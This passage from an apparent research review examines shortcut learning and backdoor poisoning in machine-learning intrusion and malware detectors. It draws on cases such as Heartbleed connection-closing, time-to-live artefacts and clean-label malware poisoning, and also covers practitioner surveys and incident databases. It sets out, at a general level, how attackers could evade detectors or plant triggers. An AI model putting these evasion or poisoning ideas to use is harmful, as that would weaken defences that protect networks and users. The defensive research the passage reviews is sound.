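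Heartbleed is an attack that tricks a server into sending back parts of its memory. Several studies report average precision and recall above 99% on CIC-IDS-2017, a dataset that includes recordings of the attack. However, the quarter of the data that Jacobs and colleagues set aside for testing contained only three Heartbleed examples. In all the Heartbleed recordings, the attacker left the connection open between messages, so the gaps between the server's packets added up to an unusually long time.

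The researchers generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool, but closed each connection once the server had leaked its data. A random forest that had detected every Heartbleed attack in the test data detected none of the new ones.

The extracted trees did not predict either classifier's behaviour on altered traffic. According to the VPN tree, changing the three bytes should have made the classifier mislabel every VPN session, but its F1 score stayed at 0.955 because it could use other misaligned bytes instead. Its performance fell to about chance only when the researchers randomly altered the first 128 bytes. The Heartbleed tree relied on very large packets from the server, which the new attacks also contained, so it wrongly predicted that the classifier would catch them. A tree can therefore agree with a classifier on nearly all recorded data and still use a different rule.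 It suggests where to look for a shortcut, but a defender has to alter real inputs to confirm it.

### A backdoor that nobody planted

Closing the connection works much like a semantic trigger. It is an ordinary event, an attacker can cause it at will, and the usual tests do not reveal the problem because the test data come from the same recordings as the training data. (Jacobs and colleagues do not report whether the forest labelled the new attacks "benign" or confused them with another attack.)

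An attacker who exploits such a shortcut does not need to poison anything and may only have to study a public dataset. But the condition is far more common than a planted trigger should be. Many attackers would close their connections without knowing anything about the detector, and the detector would miss them too. A planted backdoor leaves the detector working against everyone who does not use the trigger. How often the condition occurs is therefore a practical clue to whether it was planted, but not proof, since a planted pattern and a natural one can produce identical data and models.

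Researchers have planted a backdoor trigger in time-to-live values, and the CIC-IDS-2017 dataset contains a similar pattern by accident. Bachl and colleagues noticed that these values differed between attacks and normal traffic in the dataset. Jacobs and colleagues later found that a published detector with an F1 score of 0.999 on it relied heavily on that difference. The normal traffic came from computers inside the monitored network, while the attacks came from outside, mostly from one machine whose packets started with a value of 64. An outside attacker might pass as an internal computer by choosing a suitable starting value, but Jacobs and colleagues did not test this.

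The detector recognised none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows and 14% of the 1,366 port scans, in which an attacker checks which services a computer offers, in 12 hours of traffic from a university campus. Alerts from a conventional detection system served as the labels. Removing the time-to-live field from the training data would not have solved the problem, because a version retrained only on the optional settings in packet headers still scored 0.990 on the original dataset.

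Jacobs and colleagues found signs of similar problems in all seven published models they analysed, though they describe some of these problems as only likely or potential. They could include only models with public code and data, and they caution that their cases do not represent the whole field.

These shortcuts also affect the evidence on planted backdoors. Bachl and colleagues used CIC-IDS-2017, and Spelter and colleagues used a later dataset from the same series. A detector with high clean accuracy on such data may not work on another network, so a backdoored model with the same clean accuracy may not be useful to anyone. Trustee would probably also miss a rare planted trigger, because it prunes branches that handle few examples.

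### Audits of newer datasets

Newer datasets have similar flaws. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, examined 3.6 million flow records from a network of internet-connected devices. One machine sent 99.5% of the attack flows in six of the seven attack categories. The dataset's creators also recorded about 30% of the benign traffic on its own, then recorded each kind of attack in a separate period.

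To measure the effect of recording times, Roy and Minu first trained LightGBM only on features of the traffic's behavior, such as volumes and durations. Its average F1 score across benign and attack traffic was 92.6%, which rose to 99.3% when they added timestamps. The exact gain is uncertain because the score without timestamps varied by about eight points across three ways of dividing the data. A neural network did worse with timestamps. LightGBM's decision trees can learn a rule such as "between 2 and 4 o'clock on Tuesday, and more than 100 packets", which combines ordinary values in the same way as a semantic trigger.

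Such a rule would be useless after deployment. Every new flow would have a later timestamp than any in the training data, so a decision tree would treat it as part of the last recording period. In this dataset, that was a period of DNS beaconing, in which malware contacts its operator through name lookups. Only 0.15% of the flows in those recordings were attacks, so the detector might label almost everything benign.

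Although there was only one attacking machine, removing all network and hardware addresses changed LightGBM's score by only 0.3 points, so the experiment does not show that the model depended on them. Removing ports and protocol details as well had a larger effect on some attacks. The model's detection rate for DNS beaconing fell from 28% to zero, so it had not learned to recognise this attack from the traffic's behaviour.

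Detection rates also depend on how researchers split the data. LightGBM detected up to 14 percentage points more attacks when flows from the same recording appeared in both the training and test data. A model can therefore score higher on conventional tests by memorizing a recording.

Many datasets also contain wrong labels. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) explains that creators commonly label traffic by the time of the attack and the addresses involved. If the attacking computer also checks for a software update during that time, that traffic may be labelled as an attack. This resembles accidental dirty-label poisoning, with the address and the time as possible triggers. *SoK* (2026) audits 13 public datasets of encrypted traffic and finds two main defects, labels inherited too coarsely and overly strict filtering. Both can make a classifier look better than it is.

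Collecting new data does not always prevent these problems. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes an attempt to build a cleaner dataset on a university network. Nearly all the computers that generated benign traffic had the same time-to-live value, and four models appeared to use it as a shortcut. After the researchers changed the collection to remove this shortcut, the models switched to another header value, the amount of data a computer is initially prepared to receive. After a third round of collection, the decision trees extracted from the models no longer contained an obvious shortcut.

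System logs can have the same weakness. *Facade* (2024) describes a detector for misuse by employees, trained to tell real pairs of an action and its context from artificial ones. The paper warns that if both halves of a pair include a timestamp, the model may simply learn to match the times, which does not help it find malicious behaviour.

### What practitioners have experienced

Surveys can reveal incidents that companies have not made public, but respondents do not always know what happened. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning, and 24 said that someone had circumvented their AI systems or workflows. Only five of the descriptions concerned attacks on machine learning itself. Two of those involved poisoning, and neither included a trigger. One was of employees who felt threatened by automation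 and had delayed or sabotaged the labelling of training data. The other was of systems "being retrained to provide false outputs", with no further details.

Another participant described an accident that the company could easily have mistaken for a poisoning attack. Because of a badly configured filter, a very common family of malware filled so much of the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one.

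Participants disagreed about whether poisoning was a serious threat. Those who were concerned most often said it was relevant to their application, for example because attackers could use it to get past security software. Among those who dismissed it, the most common reasons were that outsiders could not reach their data and that attackers probably had too little to gain. The 15 participants from security companies considered backdoors significantly more relevant than the rest did. This may reflect greater exposure or simply greater familiarity with the subject.

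In 2023, the same group asked who could actually reach the data. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, received answers from 271 practitioners:

- 6.6% said that outsiders had access to their training data.
- 4.7% said that outsiders could reach both the training data and the inputs to the finished model, as a typical backdoor attack requires.
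- 48.1% adapted models obtained from third parties.

The 4.7% understates the opportunities for an attack because it covers only direct access. Many companies that keep their final training data private collect part of it from public sources. If a company gets 20% of its data from such sources and an attacker corrupts a tenth of that, 2% of the training data is poisoned. That was enough to plant a backdoor in many of the experiments on tables, malware and network traffic. To use the backdoor, the attacker would still need a way to submit inputs containing the trigger.

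Grosse and colleagues criticise backdoor research for assuming that attackers have too much control. In a review of 32 papers, mostly on images, 20 papers altered 10% to 30% of the training data. The criticism applies to *TrojanFlow*, which poisoned 20% of the examples outside the target class, but less to most experiments on tables and program files, which poisoned a few percent of the data or less. More than half of the practitioners worked with 10 to 1,000 features, so the results for tables may be relevant to many of them.

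*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) adds little, because its survey covered only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Training in security was associated with greater concern about attacks on machine learning, while training in machine learning was not, but the sample is too small to establish such a difference.

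### Where security firms get their examples

An average over all industries is weak evidence about malware detection, where outsiders supply much of the data by design. Security firms commonly take malicious files from platforms such as VirusTotal, where anyone can upload files. They often take harmless ones from more closely monitored sources, such as Google's Play Store for Android apps and Chocolatey, a moderated collection of Windows programs.

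This makes the clean-label attacks on malware classifiers harder than the experiments suggest. Severi and colleagues' attacker has to put the trigger in harmless files, and uploading them to VirusTotal may not be enough if the firm gets its benign examples elsewhere. The attacker might have to publish an app that passes Google's checks. A harmless app with a few unnecessary permissions need not break any rule, so this is possible, but supplying 1% of a large training set this way would take thousands of apps.

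Jacobs and colleagues note that companies rarely share network traffic because it contains private information, and that labelling it takes expert knowledge. A company that trains on its own traffic avoids the flaws of public datasets, but a compromised computer on its network can contribute poisoned connections to the training data, as in Severi and colleagues' attack.

### Reported incidents

Poisoning has occurred outside the laboratory. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, includes a case in which someone used a code-rewriting program to produce many variants of one piece of ransomware. The variants ended up on VirusTotal, and researchers at the security company McAfee noticed that they all had the same compilation time. AVID classifies the incident as poisoning of incoming data. Nobody identified a trigger that would make a detector accept malicious files, so it is not a known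 backdoor.

The incident is still relevant to backdoors because antivirus software assigned some of the variants to the ransomware family even though they did not run. In Severi and colleagues' experiment with real programs, many files could not receive the trigger and keep working. If a labelling system does not check whether files run, an attacker may need working files only to use the backdoor, not to poison the data.

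Incident databases do not always separate these kinds of attack. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems, grades training-data poisoning as "Realized" in its July 2026 version. That entry covers false labels, general damage and backdoors together, so the grade does not show that an attacker has used a backdoor. The narrower entry for poisoned models has the lower grade "Demonstrated". Hiding malicious code in a model file is also graded "Realized", but such code can run when someone opens the file, whereas a backdoor in the sense used here is behaviour the model has learned.

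None of the incidents described here is a confirmed semantic backdoor in a deployed model for network traffic, tabular data or control. Tajalli and colleagues ran their test on Google's commercial service, which is closer to real use than most experiments, but they attacked models they had trained themselves.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that such attacks do not happen. Every detector misses some attacks, so a company that investigates one missed attack has little reason to suspect its training data.

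If the 139 practitioners in the 2022 survey were a random sample and none had recognised a backdoor, the true share of practitioners who had recognised one could still be as high as about 2%, at 95% confidence. If victims recognise only one backdoor in ten, about 20% could have been affected. The survey therefore cannot rule out that backdoors are common, though it does not show that they are.

Public reports are also incomplete. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) could collect only 32 AI security incidents and found that published accounts often omit important details about the company and its system. MITRE did not open a website for sharing AI incidents until September 2024. MITRE's published case studies include real attacks and realistic exercises (MITRE, *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, 2024), so counting them would not give the number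 of real attacks.

But attackers may have little need for backdoors. They can steal a password, exploit a shortcut the model learned by accident or alter malware until a detector misses it, all without first influencing the training data. Many practitioners in the 2022 survey worried more about ordinary security problems than about attacks on machine learning.

To confirm a backdoor attack, investigators would need the suspicious training records, evidence of who supplied them and why, and a comparison with a model trained without them, as well as a strange mistake by the model. A company that has deleted its old training data could not provide those records, even if it had been attacked.
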